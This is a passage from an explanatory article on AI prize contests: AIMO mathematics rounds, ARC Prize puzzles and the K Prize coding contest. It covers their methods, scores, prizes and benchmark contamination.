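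Numina started with DeepSeekMath, an open model with seven billion parameters. It fine-tuned the model first on worked solutions in ordinary language, then on solutions that combined reasoning with Python code. During the contest, the system produced 48 attempts at each problem, ran the code they contained and submitted the most common answer. Numina also released its training collection, NuminaMath, which has 860,000 entries according to Silicon UK.

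Majority voting can work even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over many numbers. Out of 48 attempts, about 14 will give the right answer and no other number will get more than a few votes, so the system will almost always submit the right answer.

Voting lowers the chance of a correct answer when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. If the right answer turns up in 30% of attempts and one wrong answer in 40%, the right answer has about a 20% chance of winning a vote among 48 attempts and less than a 1% chance among 480.

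### NVIDIA's training data

For the second round, AIMO raised the problems to the level of national olympiads. In its announcement, quoted in Rute's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), AIMO promised problems that would require mathematical reasoning instead of brute calculation or guesswork. NVIDIA won with 34 correct answers, running its entry on four L4 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the team directed its $262,144 prize to charity.

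Most of the team's work went into the training data. Moshkov and colleagues extracted 540,000 problems from the web forum and had DeepSeek-R1 and a second open-weight model, QwQ-32B, write up to 32 solutions to each. They kept 3.2 million of the 5.2 million solutions, discarding those with the wrong final answer.

For about 350,000 of the problems, though, the team had no answer to check against. Most of these were proof problems that it had rewritten as questions with answers. The team treated the models' most common answer to each problem as correct. Majority voting therefore also shaped the training data, and any mistake the models made consistently could have ended up in it.

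The team also wanted its model to use Python for calculations impractical by hand, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did not do so when prompted. Moshkov and colleagues suspected that heavy training had fixed the two models in their usual way of writing solutions. They turned to a model with much less training in long reasoning, which did write code, though often only to check simple arithmetic. They kept 15,000 of its 1.2 million solutions, choosing those in which the code did something useful, such as searching through every possible case.

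They trained QwQ-32B on these examples and had it write more, then repeated the process with an early version of their own model. This produced 1.7 million solutions with code. Because running code takes time, they also trained the model to stay within a limit on how many programs it ran per problem.

To improve on majority voting, the team trained its models to compare summaries of up to 16 solutions and choose the most promising. This method, GenSelect, beat majority voting in the team's own tests, but the team could not fit it into the five-hour limit, so the winning entry did not use it.

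### The third round

The third round opened in late 2025, with problems up to IMO level and $2.2 million in prizes. Kaggle provided one H100, a much more powerful GPU with 80 GB of memory, for five hours. Many entrants used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters and just fits on this GPU when compressed.

The model gave entrants a strong start. By 1 December the best public score was already 38 out of 50, according to the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). The thread also lists the prizes. First place was worth about $270,000, and a score of 47 would earn another $1,589,248, about twice the amount offered for that score in 2024.

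Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes an entry that reached 42 without any further training of gpt-oss-120b. It had less than six minutes per problem and made eight attempts at once, each of which could run Python. It stopped early if four attempts agreed. Otherwise it held a vote in which each attempt had a weight of

w = 1 + 1/(H + 0.1)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing the solution. An attempt with H = 0.4 has a weight of 3, and one with H = 0.9 has a weight of 2. Nitarach tried more than 20 changes to the system and found none that reliably improved it.

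Further training also helped less than in earlier rounds. In *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026) describes a highly ranked team from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The team found it easy to improve models of about 20 billion parameters with existing mathematics data, but very difficult to improve models of more than 100 billion. The team had to generate new solutions with stronger open models and collect harder problems.

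Nobody scored 47, so the largest prize in the round, almost $1.6 million, went unclaimed. The final ranking differed a lot from the public one. Shuhei Kobayakawa came third out of more than 4,000 teams. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) puts the prizes awarded that year at more than $2.5 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with the unclaimed prize and probably includes money that was offered but not awarded.

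| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Two T4s or one P100 | Four L4s | One H100 |
| Time limit | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Model | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters (winner) | Qwen2.5, 14 billion (winner) | gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion (widely used) |
| Top score out of 50 | 29 | 34 | 46 on the leaderboard in April |
| First prize | $131,072 | $262,144 | About $270,000 |

The entries improved more than the rising scores show, because the problems also became harder. But much of that improvement came from better hardware and from open-weight models that other organisations had built. Even in 2025, OpenAI's o3, running outside the contest with much more computing power, did far better than NVIDIA's entry on second-round problems.

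### Luck and the missing answers

Nakago argues that the third round favoured risky entries. Each program received the problems one at a time in random order and had to answer each before seeing the next, so it could not save time for the hardest ones. A program could spend longer on some problems at the risk of running out of time for others. The most successful publicly shared program took this approach, and its score varied widely from run to run.

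A gamble can be the better strategy even if it lowers the average score. Suppose 200 teams enter a risky program averaging 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 2.5, and another 200 enter a steadier one averaging 41 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, four or five of the risky entries will reach 45, but there is only about a one in twelve chance that any of the steady entries will. The top places would then go mostly to teams with the worse program. Nakago suggests giving programs all the problems at the start, which would remove much of this luck and make better use of the hardware.

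The open-weight models could find more correct answers than any team submitted. Nitarach cites an analysis by the organisers in which gpt-oss-120b produced the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, and at least once in 100 attempts on about 49. Entries could not fully exploit this because they had to submit one answer per problem without knowing which attempt was right.

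Nakago therefore calls these problems easy to guess and hard to verify. Factoring a large number is the opposite, because the factors are hard to find but anyone can check them by multiplying. For a typical olympiad problem, the surest way to check an answer is to check the reasoning behind it. A system that could reliably judge proofs would have a good chance of reaching 47, even though the contest scores only answers.

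### An open system at the IMO

NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 IMO depended on this kind of judgement. Several members of the team that won the second round built it, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes how it worked. The entry used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, and had no internet access, code execution or formal proof checker. One version was the standard release. The team fine-tuned the second on 415,000 examples, more than half of which showed how to judge a proof, and trained the third by rewarding it for good proofs.

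For each problem, the system first wrote 384 proofs, using eight sets of instructions to encourage varied approaches. Two of the models then judged every proof eight times each, scoring it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had serious ones. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it a 1. If no proof passed, the models revised up to 16 of the best ones using the criticisms, producing 192 new attempts. This could continue for eight rounds. All three models then graded the finalists on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

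The official IMO graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, but only one point each on problems 3 and 6. The system's own judges had estimated a total of about 32, and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the contest gave nearly the same total.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues trace the whole discrepancy to problems 3 and 6, on which both sets of model graders gave credit that the official graders did not. Since both sets made the same mistake, adding more model graders might not have corrected it. The two-point error is small out of 42 but larger than the margin by which the system reached gold. If the cutoff had been 31, the model graders would have given the system a gold medal it had not earned.

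The team let the search continue after the deadline, and the system found a better solution to problem 6 more than eight hours after the search began. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 points out of 7, though they did not have the official marking scheme. The system's result on problem 3 did not improve.

Nemotron used about 4,800 GPU-hours on six problems, or 800 per problem. An entry in the third Kaggle round had five GPU-hours for 50 problems, or 0.1 per problem. Nemotron had about 8,000 times as many GPU-hours per problem, on newer, faster GPUs. It matched a standard that closed models from Google and OpenAI had reached a year earlier. Unlike those companies, NVIDIA released its trained models, data and code, although few outside groups could afford to repeat the full run.

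### The conditions for the $5 million

The AIMO and XTX Markets pages show no award of the grand prize. At the end of July 2026, after the IMO, the latest AIMO item in XTX Markets' news list was still the launch of the third progress prize.

In 2024, the AIMO Prize proposed conditions for the award. A system must receive the problems in the same format as human contestants and write human-readable solutions, which an expert panel would grade by the usual olympiad criteria. It must reach the gold standard in a competition approved by AIMO. Its developers must also have followed AIMO's rules on public sharing by the time of the award.

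The three Kaggle rounds could not meet these conditions because they did not grade proofs. Even a perfect score would have won only a progress prize. Nemotron came much closer, with readable proofs, official grading, a gold-medal score and a public release. Its eligibility depends on whether AIMO counts the IMO as an approved competition and accepts NVIDIA's release under its sharing rules.

AIMO has since moved closer to the format the grand prize requires. In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. Entrants must build on OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus, model families whose developers publish their training data as well as their parameters. This rule excludes gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron.

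## ARC Prize, 2024 to 2026

ARC Prize uses puzzles that people can attempt without prior study, unlike Olympiad problems, which reward years of mathematical training. The researcher François Chollet devised the puzzles this way to test how well a system learns.

In 2019 Chollet defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. On this view, skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts from an afternoon of play. Marcus Hutter's definition is based on how many kinds of goal a system can achieve, while Chollet also considers how much knowledge and practice the system needed first.

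Chollet's puzzles therefore assume as little knowledge as possible. He and his colleagues list a few basic ideas, such as what an object is and how to count, that children typically pick up before the age of four. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world, and each follows a different rule, so practising on one should help little with the next.

### A puzzle and its score

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, most often three. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which programs read as the digits 0 to 9. In this invented example, 0 is an empty cell:

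```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
2 0 0     0 0 0        0 3 0     0 0 0        7 0 8     ? ? ?
0 0 4  →  0 0 0        0 6 0  →  0 3 0        5 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 4        0 0 0     0 6 0        0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The coloured squares fall until they land on the bottom row or on another square. In the test grid, the 8 drops two rows and the 7 and the 5 drop one row each. The correct answer has 0 0 0 in the top row, 7 0 0 in the middle and 5 0 8 at the bottom.

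Entrants get two attempts at each test grid. They score 1 if either attempt matches the answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average across grids. A system that left out the 7 would get eight of the nine cells right and still score 0. The second attempt helps when a system finds two plausible rules, but random guessing would almost never work, because even a 3-by-3 grid has a billion possible answers.

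ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, has four sets of tasks. Chollet and colleagues count 400 tasks in the public training set, all taken from the first version, while *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for entrants, gives the number as about 1,000. Teams can test a finished system on their own with the public evaluation set, which has 120 tasks. The semi-private and private sets also have 120 tasks each.

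Chollet and colleagues also tested people. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve all the tasks without training, but not that a typical person would score 100%, since the organisers could keep a task that eight out of ten testers failed.

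### Three years of results

The first ARC contest took place on Kaggle in 2020. According to a history in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), search programs dominated until 2022. They tried short combinations of simple grid operations until they found one that fitted the demonstrations. The first successful entries based on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, came in 2023.

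ARC Prize began in 2024 with $1 million on offer.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466, including the ARC-AGI-3 contest |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208, including the ARC-AGI-3 contest |
| Best score | 55.5% | 24.03% | 91.25% |
| Research papers submitted | 47 | 90 | 708 |

During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024), but no one won the grand prize. The organisers knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their plans to work on the puzzles.

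In 2025 a team from NVIDIA called NVARC came first with 24.03%. The ARChitects scored 16.53% and MindsAI 12.64%. The fourth and fifth teams scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of less than one puzzle.

The best score fell from 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 to 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 because the puzzles became harder. Jeremy Berman's system, which has a commercial language model write and revise solution rules in plain English, scored 79.6% on the first version and 29.4% on the second. Eric Pang's, which builds up a library of useful Python programs, scored 77.1% and 26.0%. The best system of 2025 may therefore be better than that of 2024, despite its lower score.

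In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set. A news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that Tufa Labs came second and that four teams passed the 85% threshold. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

The meaning of "Grand Prize" had changed. Under ARC Prize's current rules for 2026, the $275,000 Grand Prize goes to the best written account of a solution, and reaching 85% earns a separate $150,000 bonus. An earlier version of the rules offered a $200,000 bonus and $425,000 for the top score. Under the current rules, the bonus goes to the first eligible solution, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. The organisers had reserved the right to make more or fewer awards than they advertised. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at about $450,000,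 which would fit the $275,000 Grand Prize and the $75,000 first prize plus smaller awards.

Chance can explain very little of the improvement. The two scores differ by 67 percentage points, while the standard error with 120 tasks is about 3.9 points for NVARC's score and 2.6 for Chen's. Chen's system might have scored 87% or 95% on another 120 tasks, but not 24%.

### Training on the puzzle itself

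A language model normally uses the same parameters for every puzzle. In test-time training, the system adjusts them for each puzzle before it answers. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top scores of 2024 and 2025. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that combines test-time training with altered copies of the puzzle and a way of comparing answers.

Three demonstrations are far too few to train on, so the system makes more by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping their colours. A square grid can be rotated or reflected in eight ways, and the nine colours can be rearranged in 9! = 362,880 ways if empty cells stay empty. Together these give about 2.9 million versions of one puzzle. If the system turns every grid in the falling-squares example on its side, the squares slide sideways, but the puzzle still has a consistent rule.

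A common method is to hide the output grid of one demonstration and train the model to produce it from the other demonstrations. This is the same problem as the test, except that the correct output is available for training.

Updating billions of parameters for every puzzle would take too long. The system instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of parameters W unchanged and adds a small correction:

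W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, and the system trains only those.

The model then answers several altered versions of the test grid, and the system reverses the alterations to compare the answers. It also checks the probability the model gives each answer in every version. One way to combine these probabilities is to multiply them. Suppose the model gives answer A probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in three versions, and answer B 0.8, 0.7 and 0.02. B has the higher average, but the product is 0.1 for A and about 0.011 for B. Multiplying penalises B for its one very low probability, which is useful because a correct answer should look plausible in every version. The system submits the two highest-scoring answers,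 discards its corrections and starts again on the next puzzle.

The ARChitects, who placed second in 2025, report using a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. An ordinary language model fills in a grid one cell at a time and cannot go back to correct an early mistake. The diffusion model starts from a blank grid, proposes values for the missing cells and then repeatedly improves them. The team also gave the model each cell's row and column. When a wide grid is written as a line of text, a cell and the one directly beneath it can be 30 symbols apart, so the model may otherwise fail to detect that they touch.

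### Puzzles made in advance

NVARC's entry extended the ARChitects' 2024 system, mainly by training the model before the contest on a large set of synthetic puzzles. A short program that scatters coloured squares on a grid and lets them fall can generate thousands of examples of that rule. Producing many different rules is harder, but a language model can help invent them and write the programs.

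This let NVARC do the computationally heavy work beforehand on its own machines and use the limited time on Kaggle to adapt the model to each puzzle. NVIDIA says the resulting four-billion-parameter model beat far larger and more expensive ones on the same benchmark.

Synthetic puzzles also make the result harder to interpret. Chollet wanted every task to be new to the solver, but a model that has practised on thousands of rules will find fewer tasks unfamiliar. Because the private puzzles are secret, the model still has to work out which rule applies, and it may have to combine several. A person can do this after seeing only a handful of examples, however, and by Chollet's definition, a system that needs more practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent.

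### Very small networks

Other entrants tried to do without large pretrained models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first prize for research papers in 2025 with the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters. It uses the same small network many times over. If x is the puzzle, y the current answer and z a set of working notes in the form of numbers, the network first updates its notes several times and then its answer:

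z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

The model can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. On the falling-squares puzzle, it might place the 8 correctly in the first cycle and move the 7 to rest on the 5 in the second. During training, the system compares the answer with the correct one after each cycle, so the network learns to improve an imperfect answer. Reusing the network gives the model many steps of computation without adding parameters.

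The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was about a third of NVARC's, but it had less than a five-hundredth as many parameters.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went further with CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. Like the Hutter Prize, it treats learning as compression. The network searches for the shortest description that reproduces the grids it is given. A description that contains the puzzle's rule is shorter than one that lists every cell, and it also produces the missing answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on one ordinary graphics card, but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Those scores are too low to win a contest, but they cannot come from memorised puzzles, because the network had seen no other puzzles.

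### What changed in 2026

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules or programs, and to adaptation at test time, but does not say how much Chen used either. Both ideas were already in use in 2025, so naming them does not explain a rise of 67 points.

Entrants may simply have improved NVARC, the published 2025 winner. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a November 2026 paper, thanks NVARC and the developers of the Qwen language models for releasing their code and weights. But the one direct test of an addition to NVARC produced a modest gain. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations and takes about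 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. On its own, it scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so adding symbolic search to the 2025 winner was not enough by itself.

Better methods for small networks also raised scores. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. This is higher than NVARC's winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. The result suggests that a good part of the improvement did not depend on large language models, but more than 50 percentage points remain unexplained.

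Better open-weight models are probably the largest part of the answer. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% inside a harness that had it check and revise its work. Entrants could not use Gemini, but developers of open models had most of another year to catch up. Tufa Labs, which came second on these puzzles, credited better base models for much of its progress in the parallel ARC-AGI-3 contest, where it used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as NVARC's model had. Open models also helped in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad round, where gpt-oss-120b gave entrants a high score almost from the start.

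The number of teams also rose almost sixfold, though this includes the new ARC-AGI-3 contest, and the first prize for the top score tripled from $25,000 to $75,000. More teams make it more likely that someone will find a good approach, but extra attempts with the methods of 2025 would not have taken four teams past 85%. One could separate the causes directly by running Chen's program with the language models available in 2025, and NVARC's with those of 2026.

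Chollet and colleagues had partly foreseen the result in January 2026, when they wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on the puzzles, but that matching human efficiency still required new scientific ideas. They argued that reasoning models could reliably automate a task if their training data covered the subject and the task provided a way to check answers. ARC puzzles had come to meet both conditions, since developers could train models on many public and synthetic puzzles, and a program could test any proposed rule on the demonstrations.

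The 2026 scores are strong evidence that an offline system can solve new puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence of the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure. Nobody has shown how well the winning systems would do after as little practice as a person needs. A useful experiment would be to remove ARC-like puzzles from a system's training and measure how much its score drops.

### Games without instructions

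ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, removes the demonstrations. The agent plays an unfamiliar game and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told which coloured shapes are objects or what the actions do. An agent might learn that one action moves a small square, that touching a yellow tile removes a wall, and that reaching the gap behind the wall ends the level. Later levels can require it to use what it has learned.

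The ARC-AGI-3 score rewards learning with few actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that finishes in 20 or fewer gets full marks, and one that needs 40 gets less. The organisers combine the results across levels and games. An agent that scores 70% may therefore have completed more than 70% of the levels but used more actions than the baseline on some of them.

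ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, which requires matching the human baseline on every level of every game. On a hypothetical test with 100 levels, even an agent with a 99% chance of matching the baseline on each level, independently of the rest, would have only a 37% chance of a perfect score. If no agent succeeded, the money would carry over to the next contest.

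The contest also paid for progress before the deadline. Teams that published their code by 30 June or 30 September could win up to $25,000 each time. Tufa Labs won the first of these prizes with an agent called The Duck, which ARC Prize describes in detail. It treats each game as a programming exercise:

1. The software stores the state of the game in Python variables.
2. The language model examines the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or by zooming in on one region.
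3. It writes and runs code to test an idea or plan a move.
4. It takes an action, sees the result and repeats the process.

A long game produces more text than the model can take in at once, so The Duck keeps its instructions and recent history and deletes the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that its hand-built tools made the agent worse, and that the model did better when it improvised its own. Similarly, the third-placed entrant's system could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off.

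The second-placed agent, Reki, showed recent pictures of the board to Google's open-weight Gemma model and asked it for the next one to four actions, instead of writing code. A simple rule also stopped Reki from repeatedly clicking on a type of object that never responded.

Another entrant's record shows how much the surrounding software and its speed can matter. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the first versions of an agent called Sarbloh scored between 0 and 0.27% on Kaggle because they kept restarting games without finding the goal. A later version that generated text faster reached 5.14%. The contest allowed only one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, so a faster agent could consider more moves before time ran out. Letting the agent play through code and clearing old material from its context raised the score to 6.06%, and keeping a lasting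 record of what it had learned about a game raised it to 10.98%.

Memory was also the subject of the year's winning research paper. Alexis Fox and co-authors kept a record outside the model of everything it had seen and done, and let the model search that record with code. An agent on level six can then look up what a certain tile did on level one. The Duck, by contrast, deleted its oldest messages to make room for new ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an earlier agent by Fox and co-authors that worked in a similar way and scored 50.2% on the public games in March.

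Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%, and Chen came second. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial models had scored 0.51% on the semi-private games. By the end of the year, a program running offline on one graphics processor could learn most of these games fairly efficiently, but it still fell well short of the human baseline, and the $700,000 went unclaimed. Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, but it could not win the prize because it is a closed model that needs an internet connection.

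## The K Prize and coding problems written after the deadline

The K Prize, first called the Konwinski Prize, collected its test questions after entries had closed because it could not keep them secret. The questions came from public software projects, where anyone can read both the bug reports and the fixes. ARC Prize can keep its puzzles secret because its own staff design them. The winning score in the K Prize's first round, in July 2025, was 7.5%, at a time when the best systems could solve more than half the problems on SWE-bench, the older test on which Andy Konwinski modelled his contest.

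### Bugs with published answers

SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each problem starts with an issue, which is usually a report of a bug. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A programmer fixes the code and adds a test that opens the calendar on that date. SWE-bench gives an AI system the report and the code from before the fix. The system changes the code, and the scoring software runs the project's tests. The new test must pass, along with the tests that passed before.

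The original SWE-bench has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, according to its website. Most companies report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that people checked by hand.

Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, described two ways the answers could reach a model. The SWE-bench test set is public, so a developer could train on it directly. Even if it were private, the issues and repairs would still be on GitHub, and most models train heavily on code from there. A model that has read the calendar repair may be able to reproduce it without working out why the program crashed.

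Familiarity with a project can be a legitimate skill. A programmer who knows the code well will find bugs faster, and an employer would value that. A model tested on new issues can still use what it knows about the project, but it cannot have seen the fixes.

### Collecting the test after the deadline

Konwinski announced the K Prize at NeurIPS in December 2024, offering $1 million to the first open-source AI to score 90%. As a researcher at Berkeley, he had seen the Netflix Prize inspire his friend Matei Zaharia to create Apache Spark, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data.

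The contest took place on Kaggle. Konwinski's team adapted the software that SWE-bench's creators had used to collect issues, with advice from two of those creators. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams entered. Teams could not submit or change entries after 12 March 2025. Over the next three months the organisers gathered new issues and their fixes, and then Kaggle ran the entries on them.

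The K Prize entries had to run offline for an additional reason. Programmers had already published the repairs by the time Kaggle tested the entries, so a system with internet access could have looked them up.

Other contests have also tested entrants on data produced after the deadline. In one that Sculley and colleagues describe, entrants predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the organisers scored them on later conversations. Entrants in the protein contest CAFA 5 could see the questions before the deadline, but K Prize entrants could see neither the questions nor the answers. Creating the test after the deadline protects a contest better than keeping an existing test secret, because nobody can leak the test while entries are open.

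Because the problems are written after the deadline, entrants also get little warning of how they will do. Kaggle showed a leaderboard before the deadline, but Konwinski told teams that their real scores would have to wait for the new issues. He planned to name the first winners on 11 June, but the 7.5% result came in July, and the $1 million went unclaimed in the first round. In *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, Albergotti (2024) reports that the top entry would get at least $50,000 whatever its score. When the round closed, Konwinski said that his team was already preparing the next phase.

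### From 55% to 7.5%

Konwinski had always wondered how SWE-bench's ranking would change if its test set were not public. He could not find out from the K Prize, because its rules kept out many of the ranked systems. Albergotti notes that Konwinski limited the prize money to open models, which excluded those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best SWE-bench score was 55% when the contest began and had reached 79.2% in the results that Xu and colleagues later analysed. Because the best score can only rise, it must have been between those two figures in July 2025, or roughly seven to ten times the K Prize winner's score.

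A fairer comparison would use only open-weight models that teams could have downloaded before March. The table shows some scores on SWE-bench Verified. "Several attempts" means that the system wrote more than one repair for each issue and chose one.

| System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system of any kind, December 2024 | SWE-bench | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, several attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% |
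| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, several attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 30.2% |
| K Prize winner | New issues | 7.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, but with 671 billion parameters it was too large for the four processors Kaggle gave entrants to that spring's mathematics contest. The Qwen model is a more realistic starting point. Its score is about four times the K Prize winner's, and part of that lead may come from better harnesses developers built after the deadline. Much of the apparent drop from 55% to 7.5% therefore comes from comparing different models.

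Limits on computing probably account for less. A Qwen2.5 coding model of the same size, fine-tuned on about 8,000 successful repairs, solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each issue and 47% with several. If a contest's time limit ruled out extra attempts, a model of this kind could plausibly lose about nine points. The loss could be larger if the limit also stopped the model from reading enough of the project or running its tests.

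The same experiment shows how much a model can improve by practicing on similar repairs. Its score was still rising as the researchers added examples. A K Prize team could have prepared the same way with older issues, and the gain would have been legitimate if the skill carried over to new ones.

### The cost of a wrong repair

SWE-bench measures the share of issues a system solves, so a system loses nothing by guessing. The K Prize penalised wrong repairs and let a system skip an issue. This is closer to real work, where a bad repair can waste a programmer's time or introduce another bug, but it makes K Prize scores hard to compare with SWE-bench scores.

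Suppose a contest gives one point for a right repair and nothing for a skipped issue, and deducts c points for a wrong repair. If p is the chance that a repair is right, submitting it gains p − c(1 − p) points on average. The system should submit only if

p > c/(1 + c)

It needs to be more than one-third sure if the penalty is half a point, and more than half sure if the penalty is a full point.

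If each wrong repair lost a full point, a system as good as the Qwen one could score 7.5%. On a test of 120 issues, such a system might write 36 correct repairs and 84 wrong ones, a success rate of 30%. If it then checked its work and submitted only the repairs it trusted, say 18 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, it would score (18 − 9)/120, or 7.5%. If it submitted all 120, it would score −40%.

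In this example, the system loses most of its points because it cannot distinguish its good repairs from its bad ones. Similarly, models in the mathematics olympiad contest often produced the right answer without identifying it as correct. A low K Prize score could therefore reflect poor checking as much as poor programming. These weaknesses require different improvements, but the total score doesn't show how much each contributed.

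### Separating the causes

The K Prize result is good evidence that its winner did not succeed by memorizing fixes. But the contest changed the models, computing limits and scoring as well as the issues, so the result is weak evidence of how much memorization inflates SWE-bench scores.

The organisers could measure some of these effects without another contest. They could use their records of each repair to count how many issues the winner solved before any penalty. They could rerun the winner's program with more time to test the effect of the computing limits. They could also try a leading commercial model on the same issues, since a leak would no longer matter after the round.

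Contamination is harder to separate from difficulty. If a system does worse on new issues than on old ones, it may have memorised the old repairs, or the new issues may be harder. New issues could plausibly be either harder or easier than old ones. They might be harder because people removed unsuitable problems from SWE-bench Verified, and a new collection with less checking would contain more vague reports and faulty tests.

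The three-month window favours quick repairs. The organisers need the programmers' own repair to score an entry, so they can use an issue only if it is reported and fixed within the window. In a 13-week window, an issue that takes one week to fix can arrive at any time in the first 12 weeks, while one that takes eight weeks must arrive in the first five. If both kinds are equally common on GitHub, the test will contain 12 quick ones for every five slow ones. Quick repairs are probably easier on average, which would raise scores.

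Running several models on issues from many months can separate the two causes. If every model's score drops for issues from the same month, those issues are probably harder. If each model's score drops for issues written after its own training data end, contamination is the better explanation. The K Prize could have run this test on its frozen entries, using older issues from the same projects, if the teams knew when their models' training data ended.

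### Evidence from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and used it to track its own models until February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

Besides contamination, the benchmark had tests that rejected working repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. For example, a test might require a function to have a particular name that the issue never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug properly but chose a different name would fail.

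An Anthropic model has since scored 93.6%, failing only 32 of the 500 problems. Even if all 32 were among the faulty ones, the model must have passed about 50 others whose tests reject some correct repairs. These passes are a reason to suspect contamination, because a model that remembered the original repair would know the required name. They don't prove it, because a faulty test may reject only a few correct repairs, and a capable model may guess the name that a programmer would choose.

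SWE-bench Verified still has some value. Some programmers who follow the test think that developers can correct for contamination, and that the scores remain informative for models that nobody has tuned to it. The rise from 55% to more than 90% is also consistent with the broad improvement in AI programming. But a difference of a few points between two leading models could now come from what each has memorized, or from how each happens to name its functions.

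### Refreshed tests without prizes

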